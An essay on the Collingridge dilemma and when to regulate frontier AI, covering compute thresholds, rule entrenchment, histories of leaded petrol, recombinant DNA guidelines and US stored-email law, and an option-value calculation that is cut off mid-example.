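# The Collingridge dilemma and when to regulate frontier AI

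## The Collingridge dilemma and its two halves

The Collingridge dilemma is a problem in the governance of technology. While a technology is young, governments could change it cheaply, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are plain, people have invested in the technology, formed habits around it and come to depend on it, so controlling it is slow and costly. David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in Britain, set out the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Scholars of technology policy have cited it ever since, and it now appears regularly in writing on artificial intelligence. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), for instance, treats the risks of modern AI as a classic case of the dilemma.

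Lawmakers face the dilemma when they decide when to regulate the most capable AI models. If they write a law now, they will have little evidence about what those models will do. In ten years they could have much better evidence, but by then hospitals and armies may depend on the models, and the companies that sell them may be strong enough to block a law.

### The argument of 1980

According to *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), Collingridge began with two conditions for avoiding a technology's harmful effects. Someone has to know that the technology has, or will have, those effects, and it has to be possible to change the technology to prevent them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early in a technology's life, people can change it but don't yet know what harm it will do. They learn this as the technology is used, but resistance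 to changing it also grows. In Collingridge's words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge used the car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but no one could have warned it about smog, lead in petrol or dependence on oil. Today the damage is well known, but large changes are difficult because the world has been built around driving.

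The early half of the dilemma is usually called the information problem, because nobody can know a technology's effects well until firms have developed it and people use it widely. Parson explains why in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article on some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. A new technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after firms have turned it into products and sold them in quantity, and people have had time to rearrange their lives around them. Collingridge, who followed the philosopher Karl Popper in treating error as unavoidable, concluded that people deciding about a new technology do so under ignorance. He held that they cannot list all the possible outcomes, let alone give each one a probability, as decision theorists often assume they can, so better calculations with probabilities will not help them.

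The second half of the dilemma is the power problem. Once people can see a technology's effects, changing it is expensive and meets resistance. Collingridge calls the cause entrenchment. Technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many, and investors, workers and customers acquire a stake in keeping things as they are. Parson points out that this resistance is hard to overcome because the benefits of an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. The people who would lose from a control therefore know who they are, but the people it would protect often do not. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), a critical review of Collingridge's work, Genus and Stirling identify competition as a further obstacle. When rival firms or countries all pursue the same path, they compete on speed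 and stop looking for other paths.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions three assumptions behind this argument, about time, knowledge and power. It adds that Collingridge himself criticized the dilemma and had ideas about how to keep a technology controllable.

### How to stay able to change course

Collingridge did not conclude that control is hopeless or that governments should step in early and forcefully, though readers who know only the famous sentence tend to draw one of those conclusions. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that he never claimed the dilemma was insurmountable. Genus and Stirling complain that the literature on responsible innovation constantly cites the dilemma but engages little with the rest of his argument.

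Having given up on prediction, he put his effort into the power problem. If mistakes are certain, people should choose technologies and decisions whose mistakes are cheap to put right. His term for this quality is corrigibility. A decision is corrigible when people can discover quickly and cheaply that it was wrong, and when the error does little damage and they can soon repair it. (Researchers in AI safety use the same word for an AI system that accepts correction from its operators, which is a different idea.)

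One way to stay corrigible is to keep options open. A society with several ways of generating electricity can drop one that turns out badly. Monitoring is also necessary, because errors have to be noticed before they can be corrected. Collingridge wanted it to continue long after the original decision, and to cover old, entrenched technologies as well as new ones.

Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy when a decision proves mistaken. Suppose an electricity company expects to need another 1,000 megawatts within ten years. It can order one 1,000-megawatt power station, or it can build ten 100-megawatt stations, one a year. If demand stops growing after 400 megawatts, the company that chose small stations does not start the last six. The company that chose the large one has a part-built plant. It can abandon the plant, finish it and run it at a loss, or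 try to redesign it, but each of these remedies is expensive, so its control cost is high. Often nobody can estimate control costs in advance. For such cases, Collingridge's rule was to prefer the option with low fixed costs, because a wrong choice then wastes less capital.

The power station also shows why he distrusted large units with long lead times. His warning signs were long construction times, large units, heavy capital requirements and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He found them in prefabricated tower blocks, nuclear power, big irrigation schemes in developing countries and the US space shuttle. Such projects may be cheaper per unit once they are running, but if the decision to build them was wrong, society finds out late and pays heavily to change direction.

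Planners still choose the large station, which Collingridge attributes partly to the hedging circle. Planners fear blackouts more than surpluses, so they forecast demand generously and build to the forecast. Plentiful electricity then encourages households and factories to use more, so demand rises to meet supply. This makes the forecast look right, and planners make the next one generous too. Within this circle, they count only undersupply as a mistake, so expansion looks safer to them than energy efficiency or small local generation.

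His remaining target was the dogmatism of experts. Large organisations and governments commission most of the expertise on large technologies, and Collingridge thought the resulting advice too optimistic and too narrowly technical. Experts on different sides receive unequal funding, and official secrecy shields key facts from criticism. Sometimes a few people dominate a whole field. This problem is named after Kehoe, the leading authority on lead in the 1930s, whose findings set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Collingridge expected experts to disagree, saw nothing wrong with their acting as advocates rather than neutral advisers, and wanted institutions that could make use of their disagreement.

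He acknowledged that all of this has a drawback. If the forecast of 1,000 megawatts proves right, the ten small stations will probably have cost more than the one large one.

### Objections, and the record since 1980

Croy questions whether a developer can tell if that price is worth paying. To decide how much to spend on corrigibility, a developer needs some idea of what monitoring will cost and how bad the errors will be, and by Collingridge's own account nobody can know such things early on. If no one in 1908 could foresee smog, no one could have estimated the cost of a system for measuring it. Collingridge's partial answer was that one can judge a system's flexibility by how quickly it responds to its controls, without forecasting the conditions it will meet. That is enough to rank the small power stations above the large one for flexibility, but not to decide whether the difference is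 worth paying for.

Croy's own position is more modest and easier to defend. Some effects are more predictable than others, and people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. When knowledge is poor, it is sensible to make sure that some of the options under development are corrigible, without requiring it of all of them. Croy also allows that a pressing problem, such as the search for a cure for AIDS, can justify a less flexible route, but anyone in a race will be tempted to claim that exception.

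Other critics say that Collingridge separated technology from society too sharply, as though engineers first finished a device and society then had to cope with it. Genus and Stirling trace this reading to Johnston in 1984 and Kiran in 2012. Collingridge replied to Johnston in 1985 that the story of a technology obviously includes its social and institutional side, which Genus and Stirling find somewhat defensive. But they credit him with seeing that inflexible technologies tend to come out of closed dealings between policymakers and large firms, so the way people make the decision is part of what makes the technology hard to change. Kiran proposes that a mixed group of specialists and users work "mid-stream", while people are still settling what a technology is for. If Kiran is right, the useful time to regulate may be between "too early" and "too late".

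Genus and Stirling also question whether Collingridge's preference for small steps suits problems that seem to need large changes fast, such as climate change. They add that he never worked out who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people should gain influence over it.

A more basic objection is historical. Taken literally, the dilemma implies that technologies are never adequately controlled, but Parson argues that they fairly often are. Industrial democracies have cut many familiar kinds of pollution and limited the dangers of many new technologies. Parson counts even nuclear power, which Collingridge regarded as the strongest case of his dilemma, as a success. Parson puts the projected radiation deaths from the 1979 Three Mile Island accident at zero, and those from the 1986 Chernobyl accident at roughly 35 soon afterward and about 4,000 later. By comparison, coal-fired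 generation caused an estimated 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010 alone. Parson concedes that a low death toll over a few decades cannot prove that a rare catastrophe is under control, and that waste disposal and the diversion of material to weapons remain serious risks.

Parson explains the successes by separating two sets of conditions that Collingridge had tied to a single timeline, and argues that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. Knowledge conditions concern how well a society understands what a risk is, which activities drive it and how. Control conditions concern the society's ability to act, which requires technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support.

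Much pollution control succeeded because the pollutants were well understood. A factory may use a new process, but the chemistry of its emissions is already known. Regulators usually acted late, letting millions of dirty cars onto the road before cleaning them up, but they caught up. Catching up works only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. Aviation and nuclear power were less well understood but easier to control. Nobody can fully calculate how such complex systems will fail, but competent organisations run them, engineers can add many layers of protection, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Scientific research is the extreme case, because experts could not agree whether experiments with recombinant DNA, altered flu viruses or particle colliders might cause a catastrophe at all, but research funders and a small community of scientists had the means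 to pause or restrict such work. Parson leaves open whether the outcome shows good management or luck.

Regulators have had a harder time when scientists discover that something already in wide use does harm in a way nobody knew about, as with the chlorofluorocarbons that damaged the ozone layer. They have also struggled when the harm depends on how people behave, as with smartphones and driving, and when a technology has a famous name but no clear boundary. Parson puts artificial intelligence in this last group. The label covers activities with very different risks, so a law aimed at it can cover harmless activities and miss dangerous ones. People can also evade a fixed boundary through small technical changes, as researchers did when governments made clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem-cell work.

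Parson wrote before today's large AI models existed, and these models resemble the easier cases in one respect. According to the European Commission, only a handful of companies develop the models that European law treats as posing systemic risk, though this may change. A regulator overseeing so few companies is in a somewhat similar position to a nuclear inspectorate, but it lacks the political advantage of general agreement that strict control is right.

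Parson's split yields two questions to ask of any attempt to regulate a technology, and Collingridge's idea of corrigibility supplies another:

1. What did people know at the time about the harm and its mechanism?
2. Who could act, and with what authority and support?
3. How hard was it to undo the technology, or to undo the rule?

### The pacing problem and the precautionary principle

Writers on technology often mention the dilemma alongside the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The two are easy to confuse, but the pacing problem is about relative speed, and a faster legislature would solve it. A faster legislature would not solve the Collingridge dilemma, because a parliament that could pass a statute overnight would still not know, in the technology's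 first years, what to put in it. Technologies can also become entrenched slowly, as the car did over decades.

Adam Thierer, an American writer on technology policy and a critic of early regulation, treats the dilemma as roughly the same as the pacing problem, and takes its implied solution to be controlling new technologies while they are young. Some scholars who invoke the dilemma do argue this way, but it is a poor description of Collingridge, whose remedies mostly concern how to build a technology so that people can still change it later.

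Thierer links the dilemma to the precautionary principle, and his argument depends largely on how he defines that principle. He says it requires governments to curtail or forbid an innovation until its developers prove that it will cause no harm to people, groups, institutions, norms or traditions. Nothing new could pass this test, because nobody can prove the absence of all such harms. Governments have adopted a much weaker version. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. This does not require developers to prove safety, and a government must still show that the threat is serious and the measure is worth its cost.

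The difference matters when someone describes an AI bill as "precautionary", because a duty to publish safety plans could satisfy the Rio wording without being close to the rule that Thierer attacks. Collingridge's position differs from both. His remedies are about what kind of action to prefer under uncertainty, whereas the Rio text is about when uncertainty may excuse inaction.

### Frontier models and compute thresholds

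A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, so a fixed definition goes out of date as models improve. *Data on AI Models*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, counts a model as frontier if it was in the top ten by training compute when it was released. Laws mostly use fixed numbers, and each law sets its own test.

Training a model means feeding it enormous amounts of data and adjusting its internal settings until it performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is a legal trigger based on that number. The EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by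 25 zeros. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that the Californian count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training after the original run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, which would put it between the two thresholds, and that xAI's Grok-3 took about 4.6 × 10^26, which would exceed both.

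Lawmakers use compute thresholds because developers can count compute and because, according to Epoch AI, it is a useful proxy for what a model can do. Epoch AI also warns that a fixed threshold will cover a large number of models over time unless someone raises it. A threshold can also become outdated if developers find other ways to make models more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that nearly every major frontier AI law, in force or in draft, assumed that developers would improve models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and that events had already undermined this assumption. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay, discusses an alternative from the scholar Matthijs Maas, who doubts the value of banning AI techniques and would have governments focus on capabilities. Capabilities are more closely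 tied to harm than compute is, but regulators cannot measure them as directly.

### Laws entrench too

The ageing threshold is a small example of how the dilemma applies to rules as well as to technology. A legislature that acts early has to choose its definitions while it knows little. Companies then build compliance departments around the wording, courts interpret it, and the agency in charge develops habits and gains defenders. When the flaw becomes obvious, even the statute's critics leave it alone, because reopening it may put all of it at risk. Such a rule is locked in, meaning it stays in force after its assumptions have failed because it is hard to change.

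People who accept this point still disagree about what follows. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long, and that their mistakes become obstacles that outlast the technology. It recommends time-limited laws. *Architecture Without an Architect?* offers some support for the essay's view, noting that early efforts to regulate cyberspace include examples of over-extension. Parson starts from the same ignorance but reaches a different conclusion. Parson argues that where waiting could cause serious harm, governments should be willing to control more than they can yet justify in detail, provided they can tighten, loosen or redraw the controls as they learn. Parson would let technically expert bodies make some of these revisions, but admits that this raises hard questions of accountability.

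Both sides want rules that can be corrected later. They disagree about how much harm waiting would do, and so about option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more information arrives. Legislators can avoid an all-or-nothing choice by passing a conditional rule, which takes effect only when a stated capability or event occurs, or a foothold law, a deliberately modest first statute that its supporters hope to build on. In a federal country, either kind is open to preemption, in which a higher level of government overrides or bars the laws of a lower one, so a state can lose a rule it still supports.

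Doing nothing also makes a technology harder to control, because it becomes more entrenched in the meantime. An expiry date, the remedy proposed in Lawfare, makes a bad law easier to correct, but it also lets opponents end a good law just by blocking its renewal.

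## Leaded petrol, recombinant DNA and stored email: three earlier cases

American regulators began taking lead out of petrol about fifty years after scientists first warned against putting it in. Biologists working on recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms in the laboratory, restricted their own work within about two years of the first successful experiments. The US government later relaxed the restrictions. Congress wrote privacy rules for stored email in 1986, when few Americans used email, and one of those rules remained law long after the reasoning behind it no longer held. Control therefore came late for petrol and early for DNA and email, but of the two early sets of rules, only those for DNA proved easy to correct.

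### Leaded petrol: the warnings of the 1920s

In December 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol prevented "knock", the premature detonation of fuel that strains an engine and limits its power. A cent's worth was enough to treat a gallon, according to *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a history based partly on company papers. Thomas Midgley, who led the research, calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could win a fifth of the market and earn about $36 million a year. Sales began in February 1923, before anyone had studied whether the exhaust was safe.

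People already knew that lead was a poison that builds up in the body. In 1922 the US Public Health Service asked General Motors about the danger to the public, and Midgley replied that the company had considered it very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". In October 1924, five workers who made the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey died within a week, after hallucinations and violent fits. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. Within days the federal Bureau of Mines published a reassuring study, paid for by General Motors, of animals exposed to exhaust. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and not let lead dust build up.

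The Surgeon General called a conference for 20 May 1925. Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted poisoning would spread so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Hamilton pointed out that a factory can control its own conditions and asked, "how can you control the whole country?" The industry's speakers answered that nobody had shown any harm to motorists. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official, agreed, arguing that 27 months of public use would have revealed any poisonings. Few people knew that he was a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, the company that General Motors, Standard Oil and DuPont had set up to sell the additive.

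The warnings were right about the kind of harm, but nobody could say how large it would be. No one had measured how much lead traffic would leave in city air, or what small doses did to children. The Surgeon General appointed a committee of medical experts, which had about seven months to investigate and based its findings on 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. To judge the general public's exposure, it relied on a test from Ethyl's own laboratory in which 70 per cent of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. One member used this figure to estimate the lead in street air, but independent measurements in the 1960s found far more. In January 1926 the committee reported "no good grounds" for a ban. It added that wider use and longer exposure might still cause chronic disease, and that the investigation must continue.

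The investigation did lapse. The Public Health Service recommended a limit of 3 cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon, Ethyl agreed to it, and the pressure for binding regulation disappeared.

### Kehoe and the threshold

For the next forty years the makers of leaded petrol paid for all the research on their additive. Robert Kehoe oversaw most of it. He was Ethyl's medical director, a professor at the University of Cincinnati and head of a laboratory there that Ethyl, DuPont and General Motors had endowed. Kehoe held that some lead in the body is natural, that the body can get rid of it, and that it is harmless below a threshold well above the public's exposure. He had volunteers eat or breathe measured amounts of lead, sometimes for years. This work produced thresholds of 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children, the levels at which a doctor would notice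 symptoms. The adult figure remained the standard for diagnosis until 1980. By the early 1990s American health authorities had cut the figure for children to 10.

Kehoe based his claim about natural lead on comparisons that had no unexposed group. He first compared men who handled the additive with other men in the same plant, who were breathing it too. When critics pointed this out, he looked for unexposed people in a farming village outside Mexico City, found lead there as well, and concluded that it was natural and harmless. Clair Patterson, a geochemist, had learned to keep stray lead out of his samples while measuring the age of the Earth. In 1965 he showed that industry had contaminated people almost everywhere, so the villagers had been exposed too. His team estimated that modern bodies carried some 600 times as much lead as those of pre-industrial people.

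*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) describes Kehoe's approach as sharply separating conjecture from demonstrated harm, and traces the industry's system of voluntary self-regulation to that approach. Demanding data is reasonable when several parties can collect them, but in this case the only companies funding research into harm were those that would lose if it were found.

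### Was the delay due to ignorance or interest?

Historians and economists disagree about why control took so long. Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, write that refiners used lead because it was cheap and people did not know its dangers. Kovarik blames the companies' self-interest, since they had received warnings and knew of substitutes whose existence they publicly denied. Rosner and Markowitz, in *A 'Gift of God'?*, also date the start of the health controversy to the 1920s, whereas most public health experts dated it to the 1970s.

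Kovarik has strong evidence that leaded petrol had substitutes. Petrol containing 10 to 20 per cent ethyl alcohol resisted knock as well as leaded petrol did, and some two dozen industrial countries were using such blends. Midgley had promoted one himself in 1921, yet in April 1925 he told a meeting of chemists that tetraethyl lead was the only material available. The price of alcohol is less clear. Midgley put it at two dollars a gallon when made from farm waste, while Ford told a member of the Surgeon General's committee that producers could make it for 10 to 20 cents. Benzene, another substitute on sale at the time, later turned out to cause cancer, so a ban on lead might have brought in a different poison.

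The ignorance was real in 1925, but it need not have lasted fifty years. The committee had asked for long-term studies, but nobody outside the industry carried them out. In 1943 the physician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. According to Kovarik, lead industry officials offered him research money and threatened to sue when he refused it, and the work stopped. Significant federal funding for research on children and lead began only after 1970. By 1979 Herbert Needleman had linked the lead in children's milk teeth to lower IQ. Needleman, who co-wrote one of the histories used above, was a party to the dispute. Scientists working with the industry accused him of manipulating his data, and official inquiries cleared him. Some of the methods of the 1970s did not exist in the 1930s, so an earlier study might have found less. Even so, Needleman's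 finding came within nine years of the federal funding, which suggests that a lack of money had been a large part of the obstacle.

The lead case complicates Collingridge's sequence, in which knowledge grows as control gets harder. Knowledge about lead hardly grew, because the entrenched companies also controlled the research. A government that waits for evidence therefore needs to ask who will produce it.

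### Getting the lead out

A ban would have been cheap in 1925, when Ethyl had suspended sales while the committee worked. By the mid-1930s, at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead, and carmakers and refiners had begun to design around it. McEvoy (1979) describes this dependence in *An Analysis of Some Control Strategies for Environmental Lead*, a doctoral thesis that Collingridge supervised. Compressing the fuel more tightly gives an engine more power for its size, but it requires petrol with a higher octane number, which measures resistance to knock. Lead was the cheapest way to raise that number, so European carmakers came to build engines that needed 99-octane petrol. Refineries normally produced premium petrol of 93 to 95 octane and used lead to make up the difference. Without lead, refiners would have had to use more crude oil and energy, or carmakers would have had to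 change their engines.

The deadlock broke because General Motors, which had introduced leaded petrol, now needed lead removed from it, for a reason that had little to do with children's health. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required deep cuts in three other pollutants from cars, and the company planned to make them with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. It had also sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), founded in 1970, had the legal power to act that the Public Health Service had lacked in 1925.

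The EPA required garages to sell unleaded petrol for the new cars. In 1973 it also ordered refiners to reduce the lead in all their petrol, from an average of about 2.2 grams a gallon to 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl and DuPont sued. A panel of judges struck the rule down in 1974, but the full appeals court restored it in 1976, three years before Needleman's study of IQ. The court held that the Clean Air Act was precautionary and did not require proof of actual harm. In 1979 McEvoy still thought much of the evidence for harm at everyday levels was barely circumstantial, and suggested treating the cost of removing lead as an insurance premium. The science was still unsettled after fifty years of use, and regulators had to act under uncertainty.

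Phasing out leaded petrol was slow but not very expensive. It was slow mainly because of lawsuits, lobbying and the years that old cars running on leaded petrol took to wear out. The EPA repeatedly postponed its limits for refiners, until 1979. In the early 1980s, as Newell and Rogers describe, the Reagan administration considered relaxing them. New health evidence and strong opposition changed its mind, and the EPA instead tightened the limits to 0.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded petrol from 1986. The EPA let refiners that could remove lead cheaply sell credits to those that could not, which saved hundreds of millions of dollars. It estimated that the final step would cost $608 million in 1986 but save about $900 million that year on car maintenance and about $600 million on medical care and remedial teaching for children, with much larger gains from lower blood pressure. It thought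 the real cost of replacing lead was under two cents a gallon.

The average blood lead level among young American children was 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s. It had fallen to 3.6 by 1996, when the last sales of leaded petrol for road vehicles became illegal. Other countries took longer. In 2002, 117 countries still used leaded petrol, and Algeria became the last to stop in July 2021, according to the UN environment agency's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, contrasts the two years it took to put lead into petrol with the sixty it took to remove it. Late bans could not undo all the harm, because lead remains in soil and dust and most of the damage to the children who absorbed it is permanent.

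### Recombinant DNA: an early rule that loosened

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put the experiment off. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a simple way to make bacteria copy foreign genes, so many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. So far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

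About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should replace the moratorium. No harm had been recorded, so they had to rely on arguments about how it might occur. They agreed that most work could resume under precautions matched to a rough estimate of its risk, such as sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They also agreed that a few experiments should remain off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this agreement into guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment.

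Because research continued under the guidelines, scientists could find out whether the precautions were necessary. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too feeble to cause an epidemic, whatever genes a researcher was likely to add. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested one of the original fears by putting DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. They found the modified bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH lowered its containment requirements from January 1979 and relaxed them further over the next few years. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only ordinary laboratory precautions.

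Control was easy because, as Parson says, the scientific community was small and its funders had power over it. The NIH could withhold public money from anyone who broke its rules. It had no direct authority over companies and private funders, but a public agency's decisions influence them too. It also helped that nobody had much to lose yet, since in 1974 no industry sold products made with recombinant DNA and no customers depended on them.

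The guidelines were easy to undo as well. The NIH's director could change them after consulting a committee and inviting public comment, without a vote in Congress. This flexibility was partly a political accident. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, including one from Senator Edward Kennedy to create a separate federal commission. Scientists lobbied against them, and none passed.

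A sceptic can reply that the risk was small all along, so the guidelines prevented nothing. The later record supports this. After the NIH relaxed its rules, researchers did far more recombinant DNA work under lighter precautions, and no epidemic followed. If strict containment had been preventing serious harm, some sign of that harm should have appeared. Luck is another, more worrying explanation, and Parson does not rule it out.

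If the danger was negligible, the early rule was a mistake, but it did little harm. It delayed some experiments for a year or two and made others more expensive for a few years before the NIH corrected it. That is close to what Collingridge meant by a corrigible decision. The case cannot show how the same arrangement would have handled a dangerous technology.

The case also bears an awkward resemblance to that of lead. The NIH both funded the research and wrote its rules, many of its advisers wanted to do the experiments, and companies such as Genentech, founded in 1976, hoped to profit from them. They all had an interest in looser rules, just as the lead industry had an interest in Kehoe's conclusions. But the researchers published their evidence, which specialists in other fields could challenge, and it did not come from a single laboratory under one industry's control.

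### Stored email: an early statute that stuck

In the early 1980s American law protected letters and telephone calls from government searches, but it was unclear what protected a message stored on a company's computer. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 set rules for stored messages. If a provider had stored an unopened email for 180 days or less, investigators needed a search warrant, which meant persuading a judge that the search would probably yield evidence of a crime. After 180 days they could instead use a subpoena, which usually needs no judge's approval, or a court order with a lower standard of proof. With either, they had to notify the user, but they could delay doing so.

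The 180-day threshold suited the email of 1986. Storage was expensive, and users typically dialled in and downloaded their messages, after which the provider deleted its copies. A message still on the provider's computer after six months looked abandoned. The House committee that reported the bill compared such messages to business records held by a third party, which had weaker protection. Congress understood the technology of its day well enough, but it could not know how cheap storage would become. In 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free storage and encouraged users to keep everything. People began to leave years of private correspondence with their providers, and the Act no longer required a warrant to obtain most of it.

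A court found the flaw before Congress had repaired it. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 emails without a warrant from the account of Steven Warshak, whose company sold herbal supplements. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee held that people have a constitutional right to privacy in the contents of their email, and that the Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government obtain those contents from a provider without a warrant. The court still allowed the emails as evidence because the investigators had relied on the Act in good faith.

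The ruling bound courts in only four states, but large providers began demanding warrants nationwide. In 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress that there was no principled reason to treat emails differently once they were 180 days old. On 27 April 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to pass the Email Privacy Act, which would have required a warrant for emails of any age.

The bill then stalled in the Senate. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces financial law but cannot obtain criminal warrants, had objected that it would lose access to evidence. Some senators proposed amendments, including one to let the FBI demand more kinds of records without a judge's approval. The bill's Senate sponsors withdrew it rather than accept the amendments. The House passed a similar bill in 2017, and the Senate again did not act. The 180-day wording was still in the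 statute in 2025, 39 years after the Act and 15 years after *Warshak*.

By then, few people defended the distinction, but it survived because any bill to remove it gave legislators and agencies a chance to ask for something else. Providers and prosecutors worked around it, which limited the harm, but users had to rely on company policy and a regional court for protection the statute still did not provide.

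The 1986 Act gave email new protection at a time when the courts might have given it none. If Congress had waited until it knew more, users might have had less protection for many years. Its mistake was to write a temporary feature of the technology into the statute as a fixed number.

### Guideline or statute

The biologists of 1975 and the legislators of 1986 both acted early, and both guessed wrong about something important. The NIH began to correct its guess within three years, while Congress had not corrected its own after nearly forty. The type of rule may explain this difference, though its date cannot. The NIH could revise its guidelines by itself, whereas changing the statute required a majority in both houses of Congress and the president's signature.

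The Clean Air Act gave the EPA power to regulate lead in petrol, but the agency set the permitted grams per gallon itself and changed the limit several times as evidence arrived. By contrast, Congress wrote the 180-day rule for stored email into the Stored Communications Act, where only Congress could change it. It therefore seems to matter where lawmakers put the details most likely to become outdated, such as a compute threshold in an AI law.

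A flexible rule may never be revised, or may be revised in the wrong direction. The limit of 3 cubic centimetres per gallon that Ethyl accepted in 1926 was only a recommendation, so in principle the Public Health Service could have revised it at any time, but no independent research was under way to give the agency a reason to. In the early 1980s, the EPA nearly relaxed its limits on lead while the evidence of harm was growing.

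Three cases cannot prove that the instrument matters more than the date, particularly when each is well known because it illustrates a point neatly. The two early rules also differed in other ways. The scientists whom the NIH regulated wanted looser rules and helped write them, while email users wanted a stricter rule against the government, which government agencies had reasons to resist. Statutes can also be revised. Congress amended the 1986 Act several times, including in 2001 and 2018, when law enforcement agencies wanted changes. Perhaps a rule of any legal form is easy to correct when an organised and powerful group wants it corrected. American drug and chemicals laws would test the idea further. These cases do support the narrower claim that acting early need not make an early mistake permanent if someone has both the authority to revise the rule and independent evidence to base the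 revision on.

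## When waiting for information pays: a worked calculation

In 1926, the Surgeon General's committee declined to recommend a ban on leaded petrol, in effect betting that evidence of any danger would arrive in time to act on it. Economists have worked out when such a bet is worth making. It depends on the probability of harm, the chance of a timely warning, how well late control works, and how much of a needless rule's cost a government can recover.

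### Option value and the two irreversibilities

The economics of waiting began with decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is about the development of natural areas, and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) is about a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who keep the forest can still build the road if people turn out to care little about the forest, but planners who build the road cannot put the forest back if people turn out to have valued it highly.

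Suppose the road is worth 60, and the forest will prove to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Planners who use the forest's average value, 50, will build the road. But if they can learn the forest's true value next year and lose almost nothing by waiting, they will build if the forest is worth 0 and keep it if it is worth 100. They then get 60 or 100, an average of 80, which is 20 more than they would get by building now. That difference is the option value of waiting. Environmental economists often call it "quasi-option value", which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Henry proved more generally that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

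Applied to AI, this reasoning seems to favour delaying the technology, but it also favours delaying any law that would be hard to undo. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) describes two irreversibilities that work in opposite directions. One is a reason to wait: a power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke can't get the money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. The other is a reason to act, because a forest killed by acid rain may never recover. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both, since it only compares a policy's expected benefits with its expected costs.

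Pindyck's example uses invented numbers. A policy to end emissions of a long-lasting pollutant costs $2 billion, none of which can be recovered. Each ton of the pollutant does $20 of damage a year, and in ten years that figure will either fall to $10 or rise to $30, with equal probability. If the government adopts the policy today, the benefits exceed the cost by $500 million. If it waits and adopts the policy only if the damage rises, the expected net benefit is $87 million higher. Acting now is better if the pollutant decays at 1 per cent a year instead of 2, because the damage done in the meantime lasts longer. Acting now is also better if the government can repeal the policy after ten years and recover 90 per cent of its cost.

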